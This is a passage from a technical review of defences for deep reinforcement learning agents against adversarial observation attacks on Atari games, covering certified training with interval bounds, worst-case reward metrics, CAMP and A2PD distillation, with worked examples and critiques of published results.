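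Bank Heist and Road Runner support weaker conclusions because their scores vary so much from game to game. In Bank Heist, the undefended agent's standard deviation, 239, was larger than its mean. If the student's standard deviations were about equal to its means, an average over 15 games would have a standard error of about a quarter of the mean. In Bank Heist, that would be roughly 62 points for the student's clean score and 49 for its attacked score, so the 48-point drop between them could easily be due to chance. In Road Runner, on the same assumption, the drop of about 6,350 points is a little under two standard errors of the difference, so the attack probably hurt the student, but the size of the loss is very uncertain. The student's advantage over the undefended agent under attack is unlikely to be due to chance, since it scored 190.67 against 3.33 in Bank Heist and 5,753.33 against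 0.00 in Road Runner.

Fischer and colleagues also reported results for the best checkpoint, the highest-scoring copy of the network saved during training. Choosing the highest of several noisy scores favours lucky ones. If ten checkpoints of a Bank Heist agent were equally good and each score had a standard error of 62 points, the highest score would on average overstate the agent's true level by about 95 points. The bias would be that large only if the same games were used both to choose the checkpoint and to score it. In Pong and Freeway, where scores vary much less from game to game, reporting the best checkpoint could instead hide poor play shortly before or after it in training.

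## Training the student so that its action provably cannot change

The adversarially trained student in RS-DQN withstands PGD, but a different attack might still defeat it. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from a small classifier of handwritten digits. The network still recognised an image of an eight after 200 steps of PGD from ten random starting points, with a budget of 0.1. An exhaustive search then found a perturbation within the same budget that made the network classify the image as a two. PGD searches by increasing the loss from its starting point, so it can miss a harmful input elsewhere in the permitted set.

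Exhaustive search is hopeless for a stack of Atari frames. Even if each of the 28,224 pixels could only go down one brightness step, stay the same or go up one, there would be $3^{28{,}224}$ combinations, a number with more than 13,000 digits. A defender who wants to rule them all out needs a proof. For an observation $s$ on which the student $S$ prefers action $a$, the proof has to establish that

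$$\arg\max_{a'} S(\hat{s})_{a'} = a \quad \text{for every } \hat{s}\in B(s).$$

The action is then certified, meaning that no attack within the budget can change it, including PGD and attacks not yet invented. Fischer and colleagues trained a second version of the RS-DQN student with this goal.

### Interval bound propagation by hand

Interval bound propagation pushes the whole box of permitted inputs through the network at once. Every number in the network gets a lower and an upper limit instead of a single value. For a linear layer with weights $W$ and biases $b$, it is easiest to work with the centre $\mu$ and the radius $r$ of each interval:

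$$\mu_k = W\mu_{k-1} + b, \qquad r_k = |W|\, r_{k-1},$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. The usual activation function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, and one simply applies it to both limits.

Take a network with inputs $x_1 = 0.6$ and $x_2 = 0.2$, two hidden units and two actions:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad \text{up} = h_1 + h_2, \quad \text{down} = h_1 + 0.2.$$

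On the true input $h_1$ is 0.8 and $h_2$ is 0.4, so "up" scores 1.2, "down" scores 1.0, and the agent goes up.

If the attacker has a budget of 0.02, each hidden unit can change by at most 0.04, because it adds or subtracts two inputs. This puts $h_1$ between 0.76 and 0.84 and $h_2$ between 0.36 and 0.44. The lowest possible value of "up" is 0.76 + 0.36 = 1.12, and the highest possible value of "down" is 0.84 + 0.2 = 1.04, so no permitted input can make the agent go down. With a budget of 0.05, the lowest value of "up" is 1.00 and the highest value of "down" is 1.10, so the intervals overlap and the proof fails.

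| Budget | Lowest "up" | Highest "down" | Certified? | Smallest gap an attacker can really reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.12 | 1.04 | yes | 0.16 |
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.10 | no | 0.10 |
| 0.15 | 0.60 | 1.30 | no | −0.10 |

A proof can fail even when no attack exists. At a budget of 0.05, "up" can only fall to 1.00 if $h_1$ is 0.7, and "down" can only rise to 1.10 if $h_1$ is 0.9, so no input can do both. The actual gap between their values is $h_2 - 0.2$, which stays at or above 0.10, so the agent still goes up. At a budget of 0.15, the attacker can change the action by changing the inputs to 0.45 and 0.35.

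The intervals are too wide because they are computed separately for each output, although both outputs depend on the same $h_1$. Gowal and colleagues reduced this error by bounding the difference between two outputs directly instead of propagating intervals through the last layer. In this example $h_1$ cancels, and the method certifies "up" for every budget below 0.1. In a deeper network, interval propagation also discards dependencies in the earlier layers, and this method does not recover them.

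Intervals are nonetheless popular for training because they take only about as much compute as two passes through the network. On a small digit classifier, Gowal and colleagues needed 1.5 seconds per pass over the data for ordinary training, 3.5 with interval bounds and 8.5 with seven-step PGD. The bounds are very loose on ordinarily trained networks, but training a network with them can make them tight. After such training, with a budget of 0.1, intervals alone gave an upper limit of 2.92% on the digit classifier's worst-case error rate, and a far slower exact solver lowered that limit only to 2.23%.

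### The certified loss

Fischer and colleagues used the interval method in DiffAI, a system for training provably robust networks. Its interval loss is the usual cross-entropy computed on the worst combination of outputs that the limits allow, with the correct action at its lower limit and every other action at its upper limit. In the small example with a budget of 0.05, this combination gives the correct action 1.00 and the other action 1.10, for a loss of 0.74. The most harmful real input gives them 1.10 and 1.00, for a loss of 0.64, which is the most that PGD could find. Interval training therefore overestimates the worst loss, while adversarial training underestimates it.

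The student's full loss, with the Q-network's preferred action $a^*(s)$ as the label, is

$$L = \left(V_Q(s) - V_S(s)\right)^2 + \lambda\, \mathrm{CE}\!\left(A_S(s), a^*(s)\right) + (1-\lambda)\, \mathrm{CE}\!\left(\hat{A}_S(s), a^*(s)\right).$$

Here $V$ and $A$ are the value and advantage outputs of the dueling networks, the subscripts $Q$ and $S$ stand for the Q-network and the student, CE is the cross-entropy after a softmax, and $\hat{A}_S$ is the worst combination of advantages. The squared error on the value uses only the true observation.

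Only the advantages need certifying, because the value is the same for every action and cannot affect the student's choice. Bounding the complete Q-values would give looser bounds. If the attacker could move the value by 0.3 either way, interval arithmetic would widen every action's range by 0.3 in each direction, because it does not account for the changes cancelling, as with $h_1$. Fischer and colleagues described the dueling design as particularly critical for provable training. The value output still helps during training because it shares the early layers with the advantages.

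For the first 500,000 frames, $\lambda$ is 1 and the budget is zero, so the student learns by ordinary imitation. Between frames 500,000 and 4 million, $\lambda$ falls linearly to 0 while the budget grows to 1/255. At frame 2.25 million, halfway through this period, the two cross-entropies have equal weight and the budget is half a brightness step. Gowal and colleagues also found they had to raise the budget slowly from zero, probably because an untrained network has very wide intervals and the easiest way to narrow them is to ignore the input.

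The published command for this training differs slightly from that description. It uses the notation that Mirman, Singh and Vechev (2019) developed for DiffAI in *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks*, and it raises the weight on the interval term to 0.5 instead of 1. It also places the box around a random point near the true observation, and gradually enlarges the box from a small starting size. The final weight matters for clean play because at 0.5 the student would still be training on ordinary points when the run ends. Gowal and colleagues chose 0.5 for their classifiers.

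### How much the student can prove, and what it costs

Fischer and colleagues took observations from 15 games per agent and searched for the largest budget at which interval bounds still certified the action, halving the search range up to 20 times. The table gives the averages, with the budget in brightness steps.

| Game | Undefended DQN, clean score | Certified student, clean score | Student's largest certified change per pixel |
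|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 33.00 | 32.53 | 2.03 |
| Bank Heist | 222.00 | 154.00 | 1.37 |
| Pong | 20.20 | 5.13 | 1.08 |
| Boxing | 95.87 | 90.47 | 1.38 |
| Road Runner | 9,406.67 | 5,166.67 | 1.23 |

For the undefended DQN, the largest certified change was at most 0.001 of a step in every game. Huang and colleagues' attacks used about a quarter of a step, hundreds of times more, so the certified figure exaggerates the network's weakness. Interval bounds are very loose on a network that was not trained with them.

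If an observation has a certified change above 1, every pixel in it can change by one step without changing the student's action. Fischer and colleagues read the student's averages the same way, but an average of 1.08 in Pong does not establish this for every observation. If half the observations had a certified change of 2.16 and the other half had none, the average would be the same, and an attacker could still interfere with half the agent's decisions. Fischer and colleagues did not report the share of observations with a certified change of at least one step, which would settle the matter.

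They described the student's scores as "similar but slightly lower" than the DQN's. That is fair for Freeway and Boxing, where the student scored 1% and 6% lower, but wrong for Pong. The undefended agent won by about 21 to 1, while the student's average margin was 5 points with a standard deviation of 14, which is only possible if it lost some games. The gap of 15 points is about four standard errors. The student trained against PGD scored 16.73 on clean Pong, so using a student network doesn't by itself explain the loss. Certified training probably does, although a single bad training run could also be the cause.

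The student scored 31% lower than the DQN in Bank Heist and 45% lower in Road Runner. These losses are large, but each is only about one standard error, so fifteen games are too few to distinguish them from no loss. The comparison also favours the DQN somewhat, since Fischer and colleagues used its best checkpoint but the student's final weights. They had little choice, because an earlier checkpoint of the student would have had less robust training. They reported no scores under attack for the certified students, so the certified sizes are the only evidence of a benefit.

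### Certified actions and the final score

Zhang and colleagues pointed out that if interval bounds certify every action in a game, the attacker cannot change anything that happens in it, so the score is certain too, but only for that starting condition. The guarantee also weakens quickly once a few observations lack a certificate. With $m$ possible actions at each of $n$ uncertified observations, there can be $m^n$ different games to check (Zhang and colleagues wrote $n^m$, which swaps the base and exponent). In Pong, which has six actions, ten uncertified observations can give about 60 million games.

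In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (2021), Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues objected to judging defences by certified actions at all, citing the certified sizes of RS-DQN as an example. One changed action early in a game can send the agent down an entirely different path, so an agent with a very high share of certified actions may still score poorly. The certificates offer little help after a forced mistake, because Fischer and colleagues measured them on observations from unattacked games, and the agent may then face situations that never came up in those games.

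Uncertified actions can also be harmless, so a defence that protects only the important actions could have a modest certification rate and still never lose a point. Oikarinen and colleagues compared SA-DQN with RADIAL-DQN, their own single-network defence, and found that the agent with the higher certification rate did not score higher. In Pong, with a budget of 1/255, interval bounds certified all of SA-DQN's actions and 89% of RADIAL-DQN's, but both agents scored the maximum of 21 under PGD. In Freeway, SA-DQN again had a slightly higher certification rate, 100% against 99.8%, but it scored 30.0 under attack while RADIAL-DQN scored 33.35.

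### Greedy Worst-Case Reward

Oikarinen and colleagues wanted to use the same bounds to produce a score. One option, which they called the Absolute Worst-Case Reward, is the lowest total reward among all action sequences that the bounds do not rule out. If the game and the agent are deterministic, no attacker within the budget can push the score below this value. The number of sequences grows exponentially with the length of play, so the calculation is only practical for short stretches.

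Their cheaper alternative, Greedy Worst-Case Reward, plays a single game. At each step it does the following:

1. It computes lower and upper limits $\underline{Q}$ and $\overline{Q}$ for every action.
2. It lists the actions an attacker might be able to cause, which are those with $\overline{Q}(s,i) \ge \max_j \underline{Q}(s,j)$.
3. It takes the listed action with the lowest Q-value on the true observation, collects the reward and moves on.

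The amount of computation grows only in proportion to the length of the game. With the small network above and a budget of 0.02, the list contains only "up". With a budget of 0.05, the upper limit of "down" is 1.10, which exceeds the highest lower limit of 1.00, so both actions are on the list and the procedure chooses "down".

No real attacker could have caused that move, so Greedy Worst-Case Reward can be lower than the worst-attack value. It can also be higher, because taking the worst-looking action at every step may not lead to the worst game. Q-values are based on good play afterwards, and an attacker might do more damage by allowing a harmless move now to set up a disaster later.

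Oikarinen and colleagues checked the greedy shortcut against the full search on the first 80 steps of Freeway, counting how often the agent still made its first crossing. The two methods agreed on every run for budgets of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5 brightness steps. For 1.3 and 1.4 they agreed on 37 of 40 runs, and the greedy shortcut overestimated the agent's performance on the other three. This is encouraging, but the test is easy because the agent mostly needs to keep walking forward for 80 steps, and planning ahead to cause a later failure helps an attacker more in a long game.

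Greedy Worst-Case Reward is most useful where it differs sharply from the PGD score. In Road Runner, SA-DQN scored 44,300 under ten-step PGD, almost as much as on clean observations, but its Greedy Worst-Case Reward was zero. Interval bounds certified only 60% of its actions. Either a much more damaging attack exists or the bounds are too loose to rule one out, and either way the PGD score alone is poor evidence of safety. RADIAL-DQN had nearly the same PGD score, 44,445, but a Greedy Worst-Case Reward of 45,770. Oikarinen and colleagues could not run the same test on the certified RS-DQN students because Fischer and colleagues had released neither code nor models.

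### Later certificates for the return

Later researchers have tried to certify the score itself. *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) averaged a Q-network's outputs over many noisy copies of each observation, which limits how fast the outputs can change, and then searched all the games an attacker could still cause. Agents with equal scores under PGD sometimes had very different guaranteed scores. In Pong, the search gave useful guarantees only for small perturbation budgets. The certified perturbation size there also rose and fell regularly as the ball moved back and forth, which is another reason to distrust an average over observations.

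CAMP, introduced by Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025) in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, is the closest successor to the certified student. A reference Q-network learns values from noisy observations. A second network learns to copy the reference network's action preferences, with an extra loss term that widens the gap between the second network's two highest outputs. Wang and colleagues first tried adding that term to the Q-network's own loss, but it inflated the Q-values. This supports the original argument for RS-DQN, that it is a bad idea to impose robustness on a network whose outputs feed its own targets.

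CAMP certifies the expected return by playing 10,000 games with random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ on every observation. If a fraction $p$ of those games reaches some score, an attacker whose changes over the whole game have total Euclidean length $\tau$ cannot push that fraction below

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \tau/\sigma\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If 90% of the noisy games succeed and $\tau$ equals $\sigma$, at least 61% still succeed under attack. (In practice, $p$ is a cautious estimate from the sample.) Compared with training on noise alone, CAMP up to doubled the certified return in CartPole. The gains in Atari were smaller, and training took about twice as long in Pong and Freeway.

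These guarantees cover far weaker attacks than the ones RS-DQN faced. In Wang and colleagues' version of Pong, shortened to a single point, CAMP's advantage was clearest when the attacker's total budget was between about 11 and 64 brightness steps. Changing every pixel of one 84 by 84 frame by a single step has a Euclidean length of 84, which is more than that whole budget, and the usual Atari attacker makes such a change at every decision. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) extends return certificates to agents that avoid risk, but it also limits the attacker's total over the whole game instead of the change to each pixel.

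## Distilling a robust student without generating attacks

The RS-DQN student learns from worst cases computed during training with PGD or interval bounds. Qu, Ong and colleagues (2020), in *Defending Adversarial Attacks without Adversarial Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried to get similar protection from unaltered observations alone. Their method, adversary-agnostic policy distillation (A2PD), trains a student on a recording of what a trained teacher observed and did, using a loss meant to make the student's choices hard to overturn.

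### The objection to training on attacks

Qu and colleagues had two complaints about adversarial training. It is expensive, and a student trained against one attack may fail against another.

Earlier results gave only limited support to the reasonable worry about unfamiliar attacks. Fischer and colleagues trained their students against one-step PGD attacks and tested them against 50-step ones. In Pong, the student scored 16.80 under the longer attack and 16.73 on clean observations. In Freeway, it scored 28.13 under the longer attack and 29.33 on clean observations. The protection carried over to a longer attack of the same kind, but it might not to one that works differently.

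The second complaint does not apply to interval bounds, since they do not depend on any attack. Qu and colleagues nevertheless grouped interval methods with adversarial training because computing the bounds takes extra passes through the network.

They also argued that adversarial training would require a self-driving car to witness a huge number of accidents. That could happen if the attacker interfered while the car was on the road, but RS-DQN computes the altered observations for its student's loss from stored frames, so the student can learn from them without any car crashing.

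### The prescription gap

Qu and colleagues call the student's softmax probabilities its prescription. Let $a^T$ be the action that the teacher prefers on the true observation $s$. The prescription gap is the student's probability for that action minus its probability for the strongest rival:

$$G(s) = \pi_S(s,a^T) - \max_{a \ne a^T} \pi_S(s,a).$$

The student picks the teacher's action whenever the gap is positive. Suppose there are four actions and the student gives the teacher's action a probability of 0.4. If the other three share the remaining 0.6 evenly, each gets 0.2 and the gap is 0.2. If one of them gets 0.5, the gap is −0.1 and the student picks a different action.

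An attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the observation. For small changes, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

$$G(s+\delta) \approx G(s) + \delta^\top \nabla_s G(s).$$

If no pixel may change by more than $\varepsilon$, the attacker can lower the right-hand side by at most $\varepsilon \sum_i |\partial G/\partial s_i|$. This is the same sum that explains why thousands of invisible changes can flip a DQN's choice. Training can therefore keep the gap positive under attack without using altered observations, either by widening the gap on the true observation or by making it less sensitive to the input.

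### The loss

To widen the gap, Qu and colleagues reward the student for giving the teacher's action a high probability $p$ and for spreading the rest evenly. Their gap-maximising loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{PGM}} = -p^{\eta} H, \qquad H = -\sum_{a\ne a^T} q_a \ln q_a, \qquad q_a = \frac{\pi_S(s,a)}{1-p}.$$

Here $q_a$ is each rival's share of the leftover probability, and $H$ is the entropy of those shares, which is highest when they are equal. The exponent $\eta$ balances the two aims, and they set it to 1/3. To reduce sensitivity they add a Jacobian penalty, the Euclidean length of the loss's gradient with respect to the observation:

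$$L = L_{\mathrm{PGM}} + \beta \,\|\nabla_s L_{\mathrm{PGM}}\|_2 .$$

They list the weight $\beta$ as 0.1. The table shows the gap-maximising loss and RS-DQN's cross-entropy for four possible students. Lower is better for both.

| Probabilities, teacher's action first | Gap | Cross-entropy | Gap-maximising loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.92 | −0.81 |
| 0.40, 0.50, 0.05, 0.05 | −0.10 | 0.92 | −0.42 |
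| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.00 | 1.39 | −0.69 |
| 0.90, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.00 |

Cross-entropy is the same for both students that give the teacher's action a probability of 0.40, even though one of them picks the wrong action. The new loss differs between them. This advantage is smaller than it looks, because the cross-entropy gradient already pushes each rival action's output down in proportion to its probability, so the rival with 0.50 is pushed down hardest.

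The loss uses the teacher's preferred action but ignores how the teacher rated the others. Rusu and colleagues objected to cross-entropy for the same reason.

### The theorem on the gap

Qu and colleagues proved that minimising the gap-maximising loss also maximises the gap, provided that the probability of the teacher's action stays fixed at some value $C$. The proof is short. With $C$ fixed, only the entropy can change, and entropy is highest when the rivals have equal shares. Each of them then has probability $(1-C)/(|\mathcal{A}|-1)$, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions, so the gap is

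$$G = C - \frac{1-C}{|\mathcal{A}|-1} = \frac{|\mathcal{A}|\,C - 1}{|\mathcal{A}|-1}.$$

This is positive whenever $C > 1/|\mathcal{A}|$. With four actions and $C = 0.4$ it gives 0.2, as in the example.

The proof is correct, but training changes $C$ and the rivals' shares together, so a lower loss need not mean a wider gap. The last two students in the table are a counterexample. A student that gives the teacher's action 0.90 and puts the rest on one rival has a gap of 0.80, yet its loss is worse than that of a student with no preference. Both can still lower their loss by moving towards the ideal, in which $p$ is close to 1 and the rivals' shares are even. The loss is therefore a usable training signal, but it does not rank students by robustness during training. The condition $C > 1/|\mathcal{A}|$ also does not ensure a positive gap before the rivals' shares have evened out. The student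 that gives a rival 0.50 meets the condition, since its $C$ of 0.40 is more than 0.25, but it picks the wrong action.

The loss also gives weak corrections to a student that is confidently wrong. Its push on the teacher's action is proportional to $\eta p^{\eta}(1-p)H$, whereas the push from cross-entropy is $1-p$. If the student gives that action a probability of $p = 0.001$, the push from cross-entropy is about 1. The push from the gap-maximising loss is about $0.033H$ when $\eta = 1/3$ and only $0.001H$ when $\eta = 1$. This may be why training in Qu and colleagues' tests converged when $\eta$ was 1/3 or below but got stuck when it was 1.

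A2PD fails completely when there are only two actions. The single rival action always has all of the leftover probability, so the entropy is zero. The loss is then zero for every student, right or wrong, and so is its gradient, which also removes the Jacobian penalty. A2PD therefore cannot train an agent for CartPole, where the only actions are pushing the cart left or right, unless the loss is changed. All five Atari games in the experiments have more than two actions.

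### The theorem on attacks

The other theorem concerns altered observations. Qu and colleagues expanded the loss to first order around the true observation and argued that if the gradient is small, an attacker can change the loss only slightly. The loss then stays near its minimum under attack, so by the earlier theorem the gap stays near its maximum. They describe the result as a guarantee of improved robustness.

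The expansion drops every term beyond the first, and for images those terms can decide the outcome. Take a student whose gap near some observation is

$$G(s+\delta) = 0.2 - 0.5 \sum_i \delta_i^2 .$$

The gradient is zero at the true observation, so to first order no attack has any effect. But changing each of the 28,224 inputs in a stack of Atari frames by 1/255 lowers the gap by 0.5 × 28,224 / 255², or about 0.217, which makes it negative. The curvature in each input is mild and matters only because so many inputs change together. Interval bounds would account for this drop, because they do not extrapolate from the centre of the permitted set.

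The argument is incomplete even for tiny perturbations, because the penalty acts on the gradient of the loss, not on the gradient of the prescription gap. These gradients can differ most where the theorem requires them to agree. When the rival actions have equal probabilities, the entropy is at its maximum, so shifting a little probability from one rival to another barely changes it. If an attack moves the probabilities from 0.40, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.20 to 0.40, 0.25, 0.175 and 0.175, the loss changes by about 1% while the prescription gap falls by a quarter.

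The penalty also measures the gradient by its Euclidean length, but when an attacker can change every pixel, the first-order effect depends on the sum of the gradient's absolute values. For 28,224 inputs, that sum can reach 168 times the Euclidean length. If each pixel can change by 1/255, a length of 0.1 could therefore permit a first-order change of 168 × 0.1 / 255 = 0.066. This is tolerable, but a small penalty gives less protection than its size suggests.

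Qu and colleagues connected unchanged actions to unchanged reward with a bound that Zhang and colleagues also derived for agents with altered observations. The value that an agent loses to an attack is at most a constant times the largest change in its action probabilities in any state. For a greedy student, that change is either 0 or 1. With $\gamma$ = 0.99 and rewards of at most one point in either direction, the constant is 2 × (1 + 0.99/0.01²) = 19,802, while no two policies can differ by more than 200 in discounted reward. If the attacker can change the student's action in even one state, the bound exceeds any possible loss, so it is informative only when the attacker can't change any action.

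### Experiments on Atari

Qu and colleagues used the same five games as Fischer and colleagues. Their teachers were Rainbow agents, DQNs that combine several published improvements, and each took 12 to 40 hours to train. They collected 100,000 observations from each teacher, along with its prescriptions, set aside 10,000 of them for testing, and trained a student with the smaller architecture of the standard DQN.

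The first version gives scores under PGD with 4, 10 and 20 steps, averaged over 15 games. A revision in December 2020 extended each test to 50 games, used budgets of 1/255 and 3/255, and added FGSM and JSMA, an attack that makes large changes to a few chosen pixels. Qu and colleagues did not state which budget their FGSM and JSMA scores refer to. This makes the JSMA scores hard to interpret, because an attack designed to make large changes is much weaker when it can change each pixel by only one brightness step (1/255).

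The table gives the scores from the first version. Its teacher column is back-calculated from the percentages Qu and colleagues reported.

| Game | Teacher, clean | Student, clean | Student, 4 steps | Student, 10 steps | Student, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 32.8 | 32.93 | 32.61 | 30.63 | 31.53 |
| Bank Heist | 1,603 | 1,614.67 | 1,606.67 | 1,614.00 | 1,614.67 |
| Pong | 21.0 | 21.0 | 20.3 | 20.3 | 20.1 |
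| Boxing | 94.9 | 71.60 | 70.20 | 72.40 | 70.20 |
| Road Runner | 41,460 | 16,013.3 | 16,120.3 | 15,953.3 | 14,160.0 |

PGD barely affected the students. The teachers did much worse under attack, and in Freeway they completed no crossings. Since teacher and student played the same games under the same attacks, comparing them gives better evidence than a comparison with agents from other laboratories.

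The clean scores are less impressive. The students matched their teachers on Freeway, Bank Heist and Pong, but the Boxing student scored 25% less than its teacher and the Road Runner student 61% less. Qu and colleagues acknowledged these gaps when discussing the results, although they had described their students in the introduction as being "as accurate as teacher policies". The gaps are far too large to be chance, and the smaller architecture is an unlikely cause because Rusu and colleagues' students matched their teachers with far fewer parameters. Training only on states that a skilled teacher reached may have hurt the students more, and the loss itself may also be responsible. Training an ordinary cross-entropy student on the same recordings would separate these causes.

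Scores under attack generally rose and then fell as the penalty weight $\beta$ increased. In Bank Heist they were stable up to a weight of 1 and close to zero at 10 and 100. At 100, the Pong student lost every point even without an attack, and the Road Runner student matched its teacher's choice on fewer than half of the held-out observations. The penalty had evidently made these students so insensitive to their input that they no longer responded to the game.

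Road Runner was also the most sensitive to the weight at the low end of the range. Only a weight of 0.01 produced a student that withstood all the attacks; the listed setting of 0.1 protected it less consistently. The difference was clearest under ten-step PGD with a budget of 3/255. The method fits the student without generating attacks, but finding the best weight for a new game would require attacking students trained with several different weights.

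A2PD took less time to train than adversarial training with multi-step attacks. One pass over the data took 18.4 seconds on average, against 26.0 for adversarial training with four PGD steps, 41.1 with ten and 68.1 with twenty. Each additional PGD step therefore added about 2.6 seconds. At that rate, training with a single step, as RS-DQN does, would take about 18 seconds, so A2PD probably saves no time over RS-DQN.

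### Errors in the comparison with other defences

The December 2020 revision contains three wrong numbers in its comparison with earlier work. It lists RS-DQN's Bank Heist score under attack as 18.13, but Fischer and colleagues reported 190.67. It gives 19.67 for Pong, where the correct figure is 18.13. It also lists the undefended DQN's Bank Heist score under attack as 564, ten times the 56.4 that Zhang and colleagues measured.

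These look like copying mistakes, with a number in the wrong column and a lost decimal point. Qu and colleagues printed both RS-DQN scores correctly in their first version. The errors don't all favour A2PD. The Bank Heist error makes RS-DQN look ten times worse than it was, but the Pong error makes it look slightly better, and the 564 figure makes an undefended agent seem far less fragile.

Even the correct numbers say little about which defence is better. The A2PD student's 1,606.67 in Bank Heist is more than eight times RS-DQN's 190.67, but its teacher scored 1,603 where Fischer and colleagues' undefended DQN scored 222. To allow for such differences, Qu and colleagues introduced a ratio called relative robustness:

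$$M(R_\delta, R_B) = \frac{R_\delta - R_B}{R_B} \times 100\%,$$

where $R_\delta$ is the score under attack and $R_B$ a clean baseline, which can be the score of the teacher or of the student itself. They reported both.

Whether A2PD appears more robust than RS-DQN can depend on the baseline. Under four-step PGD, the A2PD student's ratio in Road Runner is +0.67% relative to its own clean score and −61.12% relative to its teacher's. RS-DQN's ratios in the same game are −52.48% relative to its own clean score and −38.83% relative to the undefended DQN's. A2PD therefore does better only when each agent is compared with its own clean score, which contradicts Qu and colleagues' statement that their approach does consistently better than RS-DQN. That comparison makes weak students look more robust, because a student that has already lost most of its skill has less left to lose under attack.

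The ratio is also misleading in games with negative scores. If an agent drops from −10 to −20 in Pong, the formula gives +100%, which looks like an improvement. None of the published baselines is negative, so this did not affect the results. However, the table of ratios has one sign error. It lists +0.37% for the Road Runner student, which scored 0.37% lower under ten-step PGD than on clean observations.

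The comparison with SA-DQN, a single-network defence, is out of date. Qu and colleagues used scores from an early version of Zhang and colleagues' work, in which SA-DQN averaged 15,280 in Road Runner under ten-step PGD. The A2PD student scored 15,953, a lead smaller than that score's own margin of error. In Oikarinen and colleagues' tests a year later, SA-DQN scored 44,300 under the same number of PGD steps, nearly three times its earlier score.

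### Robustness, chance or flat gradients

Some students scored at least as well under attack as without it. The Boxing student scored 72.40 under ten-step PGD and 71.60 on clean observations. The Road Runner student scored 16,120 under four-step PGD and 16,013 on clean observations.

Chance is enough to explain why the attacked scores are higher. With 15 games per average, the Boxing difference is a quarter of a standard error and the Road Runner difference less than a tenth. Other defences had produced the same pattern. For example, one of Fischer and colleagues' Bank Heist students averaged 113 on clean observations and 160 under 50-step PGD, a difference of less than one standard error. An attack can also change an action without doing harm, since the replacement is often nearly as good. The Boxing scores for 4 and 20 steps may also reflect a copying error, since they have the same mean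 and the same standard deviation to two decimal places.

The attacks did little damage overall, and chance does not explain this. The student may be robust, or its gradients may be too flat for the attack to follow, which is called gradient masking. With gradient masking, harmful inputs remain within the budget, but a gradient-based attack gets no useful direction towards them. Defensive distillation appeared to work for this reason until Carlini and Wagner adjusted the attack. Zhang and colleagues similarly warned that attacks that follow a value network's gradients can fail if those gradients are obfuscated.

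Two features of A2PD could cause gradient masking. The gap-maximising loss drives the probability of the preferred action towards 1, where the softmax saturates. In 32-bit arithmetic, the probability can round to exactly 1 once that action's output leads the others by about 17, and the attack's gradient may then vanish. The Jacobian penalty deliberately shrinks the gradient. Qu and colleagues counted this as an advantage, because most attacks use the Jacobian and are harder to carry out when gradients are weaker. But this is also how masking works, unless the student's choices have become more stable as well.

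They answer the concern in one sentence, writing that maximising the prescription gap can alleviate gradient masking and citing a 2019 analysis of gradient penalties by Chris Finlay and Adam Oberman. This is not persuasive, because a wide gap in probability need not mean that the nearest harmful input is far away. For example, a student whose top two outputs are 1.00 and 0.98, with the others far lower, has a gap of 0.01. Multiplying all its outputs by 100 raises the gap to 0.76, and multiplying them by 1,000 raises it to almost 1. The student still makes the same choice on every observation, so the same attacks would work if an attacker could find them.

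Qu and colleagues measured far larger gaps in their students than in their teachers, and took this as confirmation of the theory. Some of the difference is probably due to scale, since a student's outputs can grow freely, unlike a teacher's Q-values.

The attacks in the experiments don't settle the question either, because PGD, FGSM and JSMA all follow the student's gradients. JSMA is an especially weak test, since it is the kind of attack that defensive distillation had seemed to stop. The version of PGD in the experiments starts at the true observation, where training has flattened the gradient, and takes $K$ steps of size $\varepsilon/K$. A pixel can reach the edge of the budget only if every step moves it the same way. Twenty steps follow the gradient more closely than four, but they can't move a pixel any further. In Fischer and colleagues' tests, the undefended Boxing agent did better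 under 50 such steps than under 4, scoring 3.80 instead of −2.80.

Some of the evidence points to real robustness. In Freeway, ten-step PGD reduced the student's score by 2.3 crossings, nearly six standard errors, and the Pong student lost a small but measurable amount. The attack was therefore finding usable gradients in both games but did little damage. Total masking is unlikely because the sign step in FGSM and PGD works even when gradients are very small. The gradients could still be partially masked, meaning that they exist but point in a poor direction. Starting PGD from random points near the observation would test for this with little compute, and in the curved example above it would find the harmful input at once. Attacks adapted to the defence would be a more demanding test.

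*Adversary Agnostic Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qu, Gupta and colleagues, 2023), the journal version, keeps the method's main claims. The abstract repeats that the loss guarantees a wider prescription gap and "hence improves the adversarial robustness". The guarantee of a wider gap holds under the theorem's fixed-probability condition, but the step from a wider gap to better robustness depends on the first-order argument.

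In their October survey, *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) also accept the theory, writing that the combined loss can improve robustness without relying on a particular attack. They class A2PD as defensive distillation, which they consider insufficient alone, less effective against strong attacks and possibly still vulnerable to attacks that do not use gradients. That judgement is sensible, but it is weak evidence about A2PD because it rests largely on Carlini and Wagner's work on image classifiers, and the survey's category mixes defensive distillation with policy distillation. The survey also reports no new tests of A2PD's students.

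## Adding a network that estimates the return under the worst attack

The student networks of Fischer and colleagues and of Qu and colleagues learn which action is best for an unattacked agent and are trained to keep choosing it under attack. In *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022) objected that an agent whose actions rarely change can still fail disastrously if the one change happens near a hazard. In their example, an agent can walk home by two routes. Both get it there when nobody interferes, but one passes right beside a bomb and the other stays well away from it.

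Suppose the route past the bomb earns 10 without an attack and −40 if an attacker forces one wrong step, while the longer route earns 9 without an attack and 7 with one. A student taught by an ordinary Q-network learns to walk past the bomb as steadily as it can. It would need an estimate of the return under attack to choose the longer route.

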